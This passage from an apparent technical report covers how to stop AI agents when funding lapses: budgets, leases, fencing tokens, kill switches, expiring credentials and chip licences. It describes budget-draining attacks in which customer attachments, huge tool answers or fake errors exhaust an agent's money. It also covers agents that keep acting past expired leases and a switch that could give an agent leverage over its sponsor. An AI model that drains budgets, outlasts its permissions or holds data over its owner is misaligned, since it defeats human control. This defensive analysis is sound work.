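A proof about a limit is useful only if the software enforces that limit. Bhardwaj and colleagues discovered, after finishing their proofs and evaluation, that their software checked its time limit only between attempts. All 69 of their task files declared a time limit. The software validated the number, displayed it before each run and recorded it in the receipt afterwards, so an operator would have seen nothing wrong.

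Their tests missed this because the demonstration program they used finished an attempt in about 0.4 seconds and never came near a limit. The fault also hid the fact that the limits were too short. In 65 of the 69 files, the limit was 60 seconds for up to ten attempts, or six seconds each. When the researchers timed 31 turns by real agents, the median was 48.3 seconds and the longest was 270.6. If the software had enforced the limits, it would have cut off at least a quarter of these turns, and a run of median-length turns would have ended during the second turn. The researchers recalculated the limits to allow 90 seconds per attempt plus the wind-down reserve.

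The repair introduced a new mistake. The reserve was supposed to be less than half of the total time, but the code allowed exactly half. The test for this passed because its author had copied the expected value from the code instead of working it out from the rule.

Bhardwaj and colleagues now ask, for every declared limit, which test would fail if someone deleted the code that enforces it. If no test would fail, the limit is only a label. A sponsor can test a limit without reading any code by giving an agent a ten-cent budget and a task that costs a dollar, then checking the provider's records to see when the calls stopped. Testing matters even more for a wind-down than for a daily limit, because in normal use a wind-down may not run for months.

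### Draining an agent's budget

Strict budgets create a new weakness, because an attacker can stop an agent by making it spend all its money. The attacker doesn't need to steal a password or break into the runtime. A customer could send the lamp shop a return request with 128 kilobytes of meaningless text attached. At about four characters per token, that is about 33,000 tokens, and the agent pays for them again at every model call while the text stays in its conversation. At $1 per million tokens, each call costs an extra three cents, so about 75 calls would use up a normal day's money. Without a budget, the same attack would run up the owner's bill instead.

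*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence against three such attacks: text that stays in the conversation, an enormous tool response, and repeated false errors that keep the agent retrying. The runtime divides a job into subtasks and gives each one a token budget only once, so restarting a subtask or renaming the agent doesn't produce a new budget. It also reserves tokens before each model call, much as Agent libOS does.

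To keep an attacker from ending the job by exhausting a subtask's budget, the runtime reserves part of the overall limit as recovery credits. An interrupted subtask can use them to try again, up to a maximum number of attempts for the whole job. Nothing refills the credits, not even a successful recovery. Before each attempt, the runtime checks which actions have already taken effect, and it doesn't repeat those or any whose outcome it can't determine. It then gives the agent a new conversation rebuilt from verified records, without the material it has isolated as suspect.

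Chen and colleagues tried this on simulated customer-service tasks, using the model Qwen3.8-Flash. The table combines four strengths of each attack.

| Attack | Tasks completed without recovery credits | Tasks completed with recovery credits | Share of recovery credits used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text that stays in the conversation | 21% | 58% | 39% |
| Enormous tool answer | 23% | 64% | 19% |
| Repeated false errors | 31% | 55% | 32% |

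The low figures without recovery credits support the objection. Limits alone turned an expensive attack into one that usually stopped the agent from finishing. Recovery credits undid much of that damage, but the agent still fell short of the 76% it achieved without an attack.

The defence cut token use by 76.9%, from 912,800 to about 211,000, with the largest tool answer, but by only 5.1% against the greatest number of false errors. Under the strongest version of the attack that leaves text in the conversation, it saved the sponsor 22.5% of the tokens, but the protected agent completed 43% of its tasks, compared with 57% for an unprotected agent. An attacker who only wanted to disrupt the service would therefore have been better off against the protected agent.

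A persistent attacker can also exhaust the recovery credits, which pay for another attempt at the work. The agent then has to end, so the wind-down reserve should be separate from those credits. The agent also shouldn't read new customer messages during the wind-down. If the shop's agent opened another 128-kilobyte attachment while writing its handover, the attacker could drain the last $3 in the same way. The agent can write the handover from the runtime's own records of orders and payments, which a customer can't fill with text.

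If the attacker controls what the agent does, even a restricted wind-down may be too much. Bhardwaj and colleagues let every run that reaches one of its limits wind down, but not a run that an operator ends with the kill switch. An owner who sees her agent sending refunds to a stranger needs it to stop immediately, and can reconstruct the open orders herself.

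## Leases in distributed systems: permission that ends unless renewed

A lease expires at a set time unless renewed, whatever the agent is doing. Nobody has to send a message to end it, so it expires even when the agent's machine has stopped responding. An idle agent limited only by a budget can keep its permissions for years, because the budget runs down only when the agent spends.

### A file server that could not wait for ever

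In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) proposed the idea for file servers. Workstations kept local copies of the files they used most, so they didn't have to ask the server each time. Before changing a file, the server had to ensure that no workstation would keep using the old copy. If a workstation had crashed or lost its connection, the server could either wait, perhaps forever, or make the change and leave that workstation with out-of-date data.

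The solution was to give each workstation a lease on the files it had copied. Suppose the lease's length, or term, is ten seconds. During that time, the server won't change the file without the workstation's consent, so a workstation that reads the file again after five seconds can use its own copy. After ten seconds, it has to ask the server again. If the server needs to install a new version and one leaseholder doesn't reply, it waits for that lease to expire, so an unreachable workstation can delay the change by at most ten seconds.

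For files that almost every workstation uses, Gray and Cheriton suggest an even simpler method. The server regularly broadcasts one renewal that covers all these files. When it needs to change a file, it leaves that file out of the next broadcast and waits for the old leases to expire, without contacting any workstations. A sponsor could end an agent the same way, by leaving it out of the next renewal.

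A longer lease term reduces traffic but lengthens the delay after a crash. If a workstation reads a file *R* times a second and the lease lasts *t* seconds, one request covers the read that prompted it and, on average, *Rt* more. The traffic is therefore 1/(1 + *Rt*) of what it would be if the workstation asked before every read. Gray and Cheriton measured 0.864 reads a second, so a ten-second term cuts this traffic to about 10% and a 30-second term to about 4%. They chose ten seconds because most of the saving comes from the first few seconds, while the delay keeps growing with the term.

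### Chubby and Kubernetes

Google later used leases to decide which of several identical servers was in charge. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) describes how the server in charge holds a lock for as long as its session with Chubby lasts. Each renewal normally extends the session's lease by 12 seconds, or by up to about 60 when Chubby is busy. Chubby cannot shorten a lease, so the lock stays taken until the time already granted has passed.

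If a server's lease runs out while the server is waiting for an answer, it can't determine whether Chubby has ended the session or the network has failed. It stops using its stored data and waits up to 45 seconds more. Chubby's software notifies the application when this wait starts, so that the application can pause, and again when the session recovers or expires.

An agent runtime could use the same pause to distinguish a funding lapse from a network fault. If the billing service rejects the renewal, the wind-down should start at once. If the service doesn't respond, the agent can stop taking new actions and wait a minute before telling customers that it is closing.

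Kubernetes, which runs programs across large groups of machines, uses leases to detect when a machine fails. According to Kubernetes' *Leases*, each machine keeps updating the time on its lease, and the control software uses that time to determine whether the machine is available. An optional, experimental feature lets one of the control programs give up its lease when it exits, so its replacement can start without waiting for the lease to expire. An agent that finishes early should also give up its lease.

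### When the holder has to stop

A lease is safe only if the holder stops before the grantor treats it as expired, and their clocks may disagree. Suppose the term is 60 seconds and either clock may run up to 1% fast or slow.

- The holder stops when its own clock shows 60 × 0.99 = 59.4 seconds since it sent its last successful renewal request.
- The grantor treats the lease as over when its own clock shows 60 × 1.01 = 60.6 seconds since it granted that request.

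The dangerous combination is a slow clock at the holder and a fast one at the grantor. If the holder's clock is 1% slow, the holder stops at a reading of 59.4 seconds, after 59.4/0.99 = 60 real seconds. If the grantor's clock is 1% fast, the grantor stops waiting at a reading of 60.6 seconds, after 60.6/1.01 = 60 real seconds. The grantor started counting later because the request took time to arrive, so the holder always stops first. The opposite errors only waste time, since a fast holder stops after 58.8 real seconds and a slow grantor waits for 61.2.

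The holder has to count the lease term from when it sent the request. If it counted from the reply, and the reply took five seconds to arrive, it could continue for almost five seconds after the lease had ended. The rule also assumes that clocks may drift but don't jump. *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) points out that the data store Redis timed its leases with a clock that could jump forwards or backwards when someone corrected it.

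The rule also limits how long an agent can act after its sponsor stops renewing. An agent that obeys it has at most one full term left, even if the sponsor stops immediately after granting a renewal. With a 60-second term, the agent stops within 60 real seconds of sending the request for that renewal, and so within 60 seconds of the grant. If the agent renews every 20 seconds, it has roughly 40 to 60 seconds left when the sponsor stops.

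Chains of leases can extend this limit. Suppose the runtime holds a 60-second lease from the billing service and grants the agent 60-second leases of its own. If the runtime renews the agent's lease just before its own runs out, the agent can act for nearly 120 seconds after the last payment check. To prevent this, the runtime should never grant a lease that ends later than its own.

As with metering lag, the money at risk is the spending rate multiplied by the time, which here is the length of the lease. At $50 an hour, the amount is 83 cents for a 60-second lease and $8,400 for a one-week lease.

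### An agent that ignores the end of its lease

When a lease expires, the program that held it keeps running. Even a program written to respect its lease can act too late. In Kleppmann's example, a program checks its lease, finds it valid and then freezes for several minutes while its software reclaims memory. During the freeze, the lease expires and another program takes it over. The first program then resumes and overwrites the second one's work. Checking the lease again just before writing wouldn't fix this, because the freeze can happen between the check and the write. A slow network can have the same effect, and an incident at GitHub once delayed messages by about 90 seconds.

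Agents pause like this all the time while they wait for a model. Bhardwaj and colleagues timed some turns at more than a minute. An agent with a 60-second lease could start considering a refund while the lease is valid and send the money after it expires.

The remedy is a fencing token, a number that increases with each new lease and that the program sends with every request. Suppose the first program holds lease 33 and freezes. The second program receives lease 34 and writes to the file, and the storage system records the number 34. When the first program resumes and sends its write with number 33, the storage system rejects the write because 33 is lower than 34. etcd, a data store that offers leases, includes a small demonstration of both the fault and this fix.

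The resource itself has to check whether a lease is still valid. Chubby's locks are advisory, so they don't prevent a program without the lock from changing the file. Burrows describes a version of the fencing token that other servers can check. For servers that can't check it, Chubby keeps a lock unavailable for up to a minute after its holder disappears, so that most late requests arrive before anyone else starts work. Burrows calls this imperfect because a request can take longer than a minute to arrive.

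Fencing tokens need an adjustment before they can end an agent, because they rely on a successor to present a higher number. If the shop's agent stops at lease 33 and nobody replaces it, the order system never receives number 34 and continues to accept 33. The runtime therefore has to raise the number itself. When funding lapses, it can issue lease 34 for the wind-down, with narrower permissions, and register the new number with every system the agent could change. At the hard stop, it registers 35 without granting that lease to anyone. Late requests from ordinary work or the wind-down then fail, as do requests from a copy restored from old files three weeks later, unless the person who restored it can also obtain a new lease.

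The payment company won't check the lamp shop's lease numbers, so the runtime can keep the payment key in a separate program that checks the number before forwarding each request. The agent never sees the key, so it can't bypass the check. With expiring credentials, the outside service does a similar check itself.

### Stop signals and termination notices

Fencing makes an agent's late actions fail, but the agent can still run up costs until something ends its process. Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle* describes how Kubernetes ends a pod, the unit in which it runs programs. Kubernetes sends the program a signal to stop and normally allows 30 seconds from the start of the shutdown. At the same time, it marks the pod as not ready, so new requests go elsewhere while the program finishes those it has. If a clean-up command is still running when the time runs out, Kubernetes grants a single two-second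 extension. It then sends a signal that kills any remaining processes before they can respond.

This is a wind-down followed by a hard stop, and it limits how long an agent that ignores its lease can keep running. Suppose the host treats a 60-second lease as over after 60.6 seconds, checks for expired leases every ten seconds, and then allows 30 seconds for stopping. The agent is then stopped at most 100.6 seconds after its last renewal by the host's clock, or at most 101.6 seconds in real time.

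The program can get more than 30 seconds, because the full period starts again if the software managing the shutdown restarts partway through. Forcing an immediate deletion may be worse. Kubernetes' *Termination of Pods* warns that this removes the pod from the records without confirming that the program has stopped, and that the program may continue to run indefinitely. An agent could then keep answering mail after it had disappeared from its owner's screen.

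Cloud providers give similar warnings before they take back interruptible machines, which they rent out cheaply until they need the capacity. AWS's *Spot Instance interruption notices*, Google Cloud's *Spot VMs* and Microsoft's *Use Azure Spot Virtual Machines* list the warning periods.

| Service | Time between warning and forced stop | Limits of the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Spot Instances | 2 minutes | Best effort; no advance warning before hibernation |
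| Google Spot VMs | Up to 30 seconds by default; up to 150 with an optional notice now in preview | Shutdown time is best effort |
| Azure Spot machines | Up to 30 seconds | Azure only attempts to deliver it |

Amazon recommends checking for the two-minute notice every five seconds. It also sends a signal when a machine is at higher risk of interruption. This signal can arrive before the notice, but according to AWS's *EC2 instance rebalance recommendations*, the two sometimes arrive together. AWS's *Prepare for Spot Instance interruptions* adds that a machine may be interrupted before any warning is available, and advises customers to save their work often.

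These periods are too short for many agents, though they suit a web server, which can finish most requests in a second or two. Thirty seconds is less than one typical turn in Bhardwaj and colleagues' measurements, and two minutes may not be enough to finish the turn already under way. An agent that starts its handover when the notice arrives may never finish it. The runtime should keep the list of open refunds up to date throughout the run, so that only the last few entries are missing when the notice comes. In a funding lapse, the runtime can also monitor the falling balance and start the wind-down long before any host takes the machine back.

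Interruptible machines may also come back. If a customer runs them in one of Google's managed groups, the group repeatedly tries to recreate any machine that Google has taken. Azure leaves an evicted machine off until the customer restarts it. Automatic replacement is useful for processing a large batch of files, but if an agent should stay stopped, its owner has to remove its machine from the group first.

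### Marcus: leases that pass work to another agent

Marcus, a system that distributes programming tasks among AI agents, already uses leases, but to recover interrupted tasks rather than to handle a lapse in funding. Marcus' *Resilience and Task Recovery System* explains that when an agent crashes or loses its connection, another agent should continue the task from the saved work.

According to Marcus' *Assignment Lease System*, an agent that hasn't yet reported progress gets a 60-second lease plus 20 seconds of grace. Between a quarter and three quarters of the way through a task, the lease is 120 seconds plus 30 of grace. Marcus checks for expired leases once a minute. Before reassigning a task, it also checks whether the agent has been silent for more than 1.5 times its usual interval between reports, because some agents are just slow.

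In the documentation's example, an agent dies 55 seconds after receiving its task. Marcus releases the task at 175 seconds, and six seconds later a second agent merges the first one's saved code and continues.

This procedure does not stop the first agent. If that agent was only slow, its next progress report creates a new lease. Marcus's developers treat this as self-repair, which is sensible for programming because each agent works on its own copy of the code, so a mistake usually just duplicates some work. Kleppmann distinguishes locks that save effort from locks that prevent damage, and Marcus's leases mostly save effort. A lease on refunds has to prevent damage, because two agents that both act as its holder may pay the same customer twice.

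Marcus also renews a lease whenever the agent calls one of its tools. A tool call is a good sign that the agent is alive, but it doesn't show whether anyone wants the agent to continue. An agent stuck in a loop could look healthy, although Marcus shortens successive renewals and flags tasks that have needed five. A lease meant to end an agent when its funding stops must depend on the sponsor's payment or approval, which the agent can't provide for itself.

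### Choosing the term

Short terms stop an unfunded agent quickly, but they also end agents whose sponsors are still paying when renewal fails. Chubby's records give a rough idea of how often this would happen. Over a combined 700 days of operation at several installations, Burrows counted 61 outages, 52 of which lasted less than 30 seconds. An agent that relied on an equally reliable renewal service and could survive 30 seconds without it would stop by mistake about once every 78 days, compared with every 11 or 12 days if it could tolerate no outage. These figures are from 2006 and exclude faults in a client's own network, so the exact numbers matter less than the improvement from tolerating a 30-second outage.

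False endings can do far more harm than the outages that cause them. One group of Google developers built a system of hundreds of machines that started a recovery lasting tens of minutes whenever Chubby changed its master server, even though the change usually took seconds. An agent that emailed every customer a farewell after a 20-second network fault would make the same mistake. Pausing before ending makes short lease terms much safer, but it adds the length of the pause to the longest possible run.

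A human sponsor can't approve a renewal every minute, so an agent needs two leases. The runtime can automatically renew a lease of a few minutes, but only while a longer authorisation from the sponsor is in force. The length of that authorisation determines how long a forgotten agent keeps running. If the lamp shop's owner forgot her agent, which costs $4.42 a day, she would lose at most about $31 with a weekly authorisation and $133 with a monthly one. But a weekly authorisation could leave customers without refunds whenever she took a fortnight's holiday, so a monthly one with several reminders is probably better for her. An agent that can rent large servers, as the DN42 agent could, needs an authorisation much shorter than a day.

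## Microsoft Entra and forgotten company agents: credentials that expire

A forgotten agent that has stopped working costs almost nothing, so nobody is likely to notice it on a bill, but its keys may still work. Companies set up agents for a single project or employee, and when the project ends or the employee leaves, the agent often keeps its access to mail, files and customer records. Elastic's *Revoke or delete an OAuth client or connection* warns that even removing someone from a company's sign-in system doesn't revoke the connections that person made to Elastic's software, so an administrator has to revoke them by hand.

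### How many agents are dormant

*Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a study by Arrakis Security, which sells protection for AI agents. Over 12 weeks, the company examined thousands of agents in its customers' working systems and checked when each had last run. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run for 60 days, and 44% had not run for 180 days.

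The 60-day figure includes agents that are only waiting for their next job. An agent that prepares quarterly accounts can easily sit idle for 60 days but not for 180, so the 180-day figure of 44% is the better estimate of how many are abandoned, although a few of those agents may run once a year.

Someone outside the company could also start about a quarter of the dormant agents through a web address, and these agents had no way to verify who was calling. Once started, they would run with whatever access they still had. Across the whole sample, 19% of agents used non-expiring keys stored in their configuration.

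Arrakis has a commercial interest in finding forgotten agents, and its customers may not be typical. Its figures also measure how much access idle agents have, not how often anyone misuses it.

### Microsoft's inactivity policy

Microsoft Entra is a service that companies use to control who can sign in and what they can open. It also gives agents identities of their own, separate from those of employees. Bradley (2026), in *Microsoft offers free clean-up for inactive Agent IDs*, describes a free policy that retires these identities in three steps:

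1. After 60 days of inactivity, Microsoft notifies the agent's owners and sponsors.
2. After 90 days, it disables the identity.
3. After 455 days, it deletes the identity.

In Microsoft's terms, an agent's "owner" handles its technical administration, and its "sponsor" is accountable for its purpose. The sponsor therefore doesn't have to be the person who pays for the agent.

An administrator must turn on the policy and can exempt particular agents, but cannot change the number of days. For agents without an owner or sponsor, the administrator can choose another recipient for the warnings, such as a shared mailbox. The policy is still a preview, which Microsoft doesn't recommend for production use, though Bradley advises turning it on anyway.

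The long gap before deletion helps agents that work once a year. For example, if an agent prepares a tax return every 1 April, Microsoft disables it at the end of June and it fails the following April. Its owner then has 90 days to restore it before Microsoft deletes it. An exemption would avoid the failure, but then nothing would end the agent by default.

A sponsor can disable an agent, but only an owner or administrator can re-enable it. An administrator can also retire all the agents the company created from a blueprint by permanently deleting the local record of that blueprint. Microsoft says that these agents can then no longer sign in and that it permanently removes them after 30 days.

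Some standards allow less than ninety days. STIG Viewer's *Microsoft Entra ID must automatically disable accounts after a 35-day period* (2025) gives a security rule for American defence systems that requires ordinary accounts to be disabled after 35 days of inactivity. It points out that the owner of an idle account won't notice if somebody else starts using it.

The inactivity policy's larger weakness is that, like Marcus's leases, it treats activity as a reason to continue. An agent that kept answering mail for a closed lamp shop would never become inactive. Some of Microsoft's other policies are closer to a lease. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, an independent tracker of changes to Microsoft's documentation, lists policies that include periodic reconfirmation, a grace period and enforcement. These policies require a paid licence, whereas the inactivity policy is free.

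Microsoft Entra can also transfer sponsorship automatically when an agent's sponsor changes jobs or leaves. This keeps somebody accountable, but it may also keep an agent running under a sponsor who never asked for it. For an agent that should end by default, it would be safer if the transfer lapsed unless the new sponsor accepted it.

Disabling an Entra identity does not affect keys that other companies issued. If the agent has a permanent key to a payment company in its configuration, that key still works.

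### Expiry and revocation

Short-lived credentials limit the damage because they stop working even if nobody remembers the agent. The agent proves its identity to an issuer, such as Entra. The issuer returns a token, a signed statement of who the holder is, what it may do and when the permission ends. The agent sends the token with each request, and the service checks the signature and compares the end time with its own clock. Before the token expires, the agent asks the issuer for another. If the issuer refuses, the agent loses access when the old token expires, and nobody has to contact the service.

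Most such tokens last about an hour. Microsoft's ordinary access tokens expire after 60 to 90 minutes, and administrators can set a shorter lifetime for sensitive applications. AWS's temporary credentials for a role last an hour by default and can be set to last from 15 minutes to 12 hours. Programs inside a company often identify themselves to each other with certificates instead. The default lifetime of these certificates is an hour in SPIRE, an open-source system that issues them, and 24 hours in Istio, which manages traffic between programs.

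Revoking a token means cancelling it before it expires, and this works only if the revocation reaches every service that accepts the token. Identity Authority's *Token Revocation* explains that a revoked token's signature is still valid, so a service that doesn't also check for revocation can keep accepting the token until it expires.

In *Microsoft Entra ID under the hood*, Wiggers (2026) signed the same user in from two programs. They were identical except for one line of configuration in the first, which marked it as able to handle early revocation. Microsoft gave the first program a token valid for 1,439 minutes, almost 24 hours, and the second a token valid for 65 minutes. When Wiggers revoked the user's sessions, the first program lost access four seconds later, while the second kept working until its token expired.

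The 24-hour token is safe only if somebody revokes it. Microsoft revokes tokens early in response to five events, such as a password change or a disabled account, but a funding lapse isn't one of them. Suppose funding lapses just after both programs receive their tokens. If the issuer refuses to renew the tokens but nobody revokes them, the first program keeps its access for almost a day and the second for about an hour. At $50 an hour, the first could spend $1,199 and the second $54. A runtime that uses long tokens therefore has to revoke them when funding lapses.

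Even then, the revocation may not reach the service the agent is using. Redmond (2026) explains in *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* that Microsoft's core mail, file and chat services support early revocation, but others don't. Wiggers found that one of the others is Azure Resource Manager, through which customers rent and delete machines, so an agent that can run up large bills needs short-lived tokens for that service.

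### MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch

Someone also has to decide to revoke access. Okta, which sells identity software, tells customers that its kill switch for agents is entirely manual. An administrator has to disable the agent's record, its linked application and the server that authorises it. The agent then gets no new tokens, but its existing ones remain valid until they expire or an administrator revokes them.

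MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* describes a product that blocks an agent without waiting for its tokens to expire. MuleSoft sells software that connects companies' systems, including gateways between agents and the models they call. One component monitors this traffic and flags suspicious behaviour. If a person reviews the flag and quarantines the agent, a second component, Agent Kill Switch, blocks its requests to the model. MuleSoft claims that the quarantine is instant and that an administrator can reverse a mistake in seconds, but its documentation gives no measurements for either.

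Like other kill switches, the product depends on a person responding, and it also needs careful setup. If the company adds no detection rules, the monitor lets every request through, and the kill switch protects only the gateways where the company has applied it. Quarantine blocks the agent's access to the model. MuleSoft says that quarantine stops the agent from acting, but a refund program that the agent has already started could still use the shop's payment key.

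### Macaroons: tokens that can only get weaker

Agents often share their access with sub-agents. If the shop's agent gives a sub-agent a copy of its own token, the sub-agent can do everything the agent can until the token expires. The agent could ask the issuer for a narrower token, but it would have to do so every time it delegated a task.

Macaroons, tokens that researchers at Google introduced in 2014, avoid this. Any holder can add a restriction, such as an earlier expiry time, without contacting the issuer, but no holder can remove one.

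Suppose the shop's order system issues a macaroon to the agent. The system has a secret key *K*, and it uses a function called HMAC, which turns a key and a text into a short code. Nobody can feasibly work out the key from the code. The system gives the macaroon an identifier and computes its first code:

*s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, identifier)

It then adds the restriction "before 18:00", using the first code as the key for the second:

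*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "before 18:00")

The agent receives the identifier, the restriction and *s*₁, but not *s*₀. At two o'clock, it wants a sub-agent to look up a return, which should take ten minutes. It adds "before 14:10" in the same way:

*s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "before 14:10")

The sub-agent receives the identifier, both restrictions and *s*₂. When it makes a request, the order system starts from *K*, repeats the three calculations and checks that the result matches *s*₂. It also checks that every restriction holds, so the sub-agent loses access at 14:10, while the agent can continue until 18:00.

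If the sub-agent deleted "before 14:10", it would need *s*₁ to make the shorter list valid, and it can't compute *s*₁ from *s*₂. Adding "before 20:00" wouldn't help either, because the earlier times would still apply. The agent can use the same method to restrict the sub-agent to order 311.

Several sub-agents can each use a macaroon's full permission. If the agent gives two of them a macaroon for refunds of up to $100, together they can refund $200 unless the order system keeps a total. A stolen macaroon also works until it expires, so it should expire as early as the task allows. A macaroon is useful only at a service that can check it, and the shop's payment company may not be able to.

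### How access outlives a token

A one-hour access token doesn't necessarily limit an agent to an hour, because many issuers also provide a refresh token, a longer-lasting credential that the agent exchanges for new access tokens. The issuer checks whether the refresh token is still valid, but not whether anyone is still paying for the agent. The closed lamp shop's agent could keep renewing its access every hour, much as automatic top-up would keep refilling its balance.

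Refresh tokens also make it easier to revive a stopped agent. If the runtime saves one with the agent's files, someone who restores those files three weeks later may be able to exchange it for a working access token, even though the old access token has expired. The runtime should keep refresh tokens outside the agent's saved state and revoke them at the hard stop.

Permanent keys in configuration files are worse because they need no renewal, and copies can end up in backups and shared code. GitHub offers one remedy by letting anyone who finds an exposed GitHub token submit it for revocation, even if it belongs to someone else (GitHub, 2026). GitHub then cancels the token and records this in the owner's security log. A colleague who found an abandoned agent's token could therefore disable it without first finding out who created the agent, but this works only for GitHub's own tokens.

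Access can also outlast both the token and the account. Wes (2026) notes in *The Token Was Not a Session. It Was a Signing Dependency* that defenders can revoke a token or disable an account and still leave an attacker with working access elsewhere. For example, a service may check the token only when it opens a session, then keep that session open for days. For expiry to cut off access, the service has to end the session no later than the token expires.

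Rented machines can also keep running after a credential expires. The DN42 agent's AWS key was due to expire within a week, but AWS would have continued to charge for the servers the agent had already started, and the agent would no longer have had a key to shut them down. The runtime has to stop such machines while it still has a valid credential, or keep a separate one for that purpose.

### Checking the balance before renewal

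The fix is to make the issuer check the agent's funding before every renewal, so that a refresh token lets the agent request more time but doesn't guarantee it. When the shop's agent asks for a new token, the issuer checks the agent's balance and the owner's current authorisation. If both are in order, it issues a token for ordinary work. If funding has lapsed, it issues a wind-down token that lets the agent look up refunds and write to customers but not accept orders. After the hard stop, it issues no tokens.

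The balance can also determine how long each token lasts. Let *m* be the money left for ordinary work, excluding the wind-down reserve, and *r* the fastest rate at which the agent can spend. The token should last no longer than:

token lifetime ≤ *m*/*r*

With $10 left and a maximum rate of $50 an hour, a token can last at most 12 minutes. If the agent spends only $2 in that time, it has $8 left and can get a token for another 9.6 minutes. Once the formula gives less than a minute, the issuer can switch to the wind-down, leaving less than 84 cents of the ordinary budget unspent. This works only if the balance is up to date and spending stops when the token expires. Rented machines also need the shutdown reserve that Ciliberto and colleagues describe.

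Macaroons offer another way to make the same check. The order system can add a restriction that requires recent confirmation from a separate billing service, which tracks the agent's balance. The agent must then get a new confirmation every few minutes and present it with the macaroon. The order system doesn't need to know the balance, and the agent can't remove the restriction. If the billing service stops issuing confirmations, the agent and every sub-agent that received a copy of the macaroon lose access.

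Outside companies will accept the keys they issued without checking the shop's balance. As with lease numbers, a separate program therefore has to hold the payment key, and it would accept requests only with the runtime's short-lived tokens. This works only if the owner controls every copy of the key, which is impossible if the agent creates its own key, as it can with a cryptocurrency wallet, whose key never expires.

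## Operating licences for AI chips: a dead-man switch in hardware

An agent that holds a permanent key still can't act without a computer. Some researchers therefore want to build a dead-man switch into the computer's chips, so that a chip stops working unless somebody keeps renewing its permission.

### Silence that stops a machine and silence that starts something

Dead-man switches became common on electric trams and trains, where the driver often worked alone. A steam engine also had a fireman, who could usually stop the train if the driver collapsed. On an electric train, the driver had to hold down a handle or pedal, and releasing it cut the power and applied the brakes.

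A constant signal can continue after the driver is incapacitated. In 2003, a train driver near Waterfall, south of Sydney, had a heart attack, and his slumped body kept the pedal down. The train derailed at high speed, killing him and six others. Many modern systems therefore require a signal that changes. In one common European design, the driver must briefly release the pedal after holding it for 30 seconds. Automatic top-up has the same flaw as the constant signal, because it keeps charging a stored credit card after the owner has forgotten the agent.

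A missing signal can also trigger an action. Russia's Dead Hand system can launch nuclear missiles even if an attack has killed the country's leaders. On a smaller scale, a program can send a stored message or delete files when its owner hasn't logged in for a week.

A dead-man switch suits an agent only if it stops the machine, rather than triggering an action such as publishing a file. If a signal goes missing by mistake, a stopped agent can usually resume, but nobody can recall a published file. An action also needs a working machine and money to run it, which a funding lapse takes away. A switch that triggers an action could also give the agent a hold over its sponsor. If the lamp shop's agent would publish the customer list when payments stopped, the owner would have to keep paying to prevent it. A wind-down does act when funding stops, but only to close existing business.

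### How a chip licence works

The main proposal comes from *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It is about enforcing American export controls on AI chips, which smugglers already evade. Each data-centre chip would contain a security module that blocks the chip unless it has current firmware (the built-in software that controls the chip) and, where the rules require one, a current operating licence. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence periodically, much as a software company renews a product key.

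Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, works out the details. A licence is a small file containing the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks of the chip's internal clock. The regulator signs the file with a private key. The chip holds the matching public key, which can check a signature but can't create one. The chip then works as follows:

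1. When it starts up or uses up its last allowance, the firmware looks for a stored licence.
2. The firmware checks the signature, the chip's identity number and whether the licence number is higher than any it has used before. A licence therefore works on only one chip, and only once.
3. It records the licence number in protected memory and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. The meter counts down with each clock cycle. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it reports an error and does no further calculations.

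Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. On a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second, the licence lasts about 588,000 seconds, or just under seven days.

Clock cycles roughly measure how long the chip has been in use, so this licence resembles a lease. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a licence that instead permits a set amount of work, such as a fixed number of operations. When the chip has done that much work, it shuts down or continues at reduced capacity. Such an allowance could last for months on a lightly used chip. Owners could also stockpile unused licences of either kind, so Petrie suggests that regulators demand proof that a chip has used its earlier licences before they issue more.

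Neither halting the chip when its allowance reaches zero nor reducing its capacity ends an agent gracefully. A halt interrupts whatever the chip is calculating, and reduced capacity slows the agent without limiting its actions. A slowed agent could still send a refund, for example, because that takes very little computing. The runtime would have to monitor the remaining allowance and start the wind-down before it ran out.

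A chip licence is also poorly suited to stopping a single agent when its sponsor doesn't pay. The lamp shop's agent calls a model on its provider's chips, which also serve many other customers. The provider would keep those chips licensed whether or not the shop's owner paid, and letting the licence lapse would cut off the other customers too. A licence could stop an agent after a funding lapse only if the agent had whole chips to itself and the issuer checked for payment before each renewal.

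### From proposal to law

Much of the technology already exists. CNAS points out that iPhones use on-chip checks to block unauthorised apps, and that Google remotely verifies that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. Some commercial hardware already uses operating licences. But most of these products aren't designed to resist a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to add adequate protection. It recommended starting with firmware for exported chips, then making chips that show permanent traces of tampering, and eventually chips that resist tampering well enough to need few inspections.

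Researchers later proposed more flexible controls. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a separate processor that could be used to make verifiable claims about what an AI chip has done and will do.

American lawmakers have focused on tracking chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) reports that the government could choose among methods such as periodic audits and location signals, and would have up to a year to impose the tracking requirement on exported chips. The semiconductor industry's trade association called the rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". However, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports Representative Bill Foster's account that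 Nvidia staff privately told him they could track the chips.

The act was one of three chip bills under consideration for the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by 4 December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to include three chip-export bills, but Congress had yet to pass the package. A location signal could expose a smuggled chip, but the chip would keep working until somebody acted, whereas a chip with an operating licence would stop by itself.

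### Objections to chip licences

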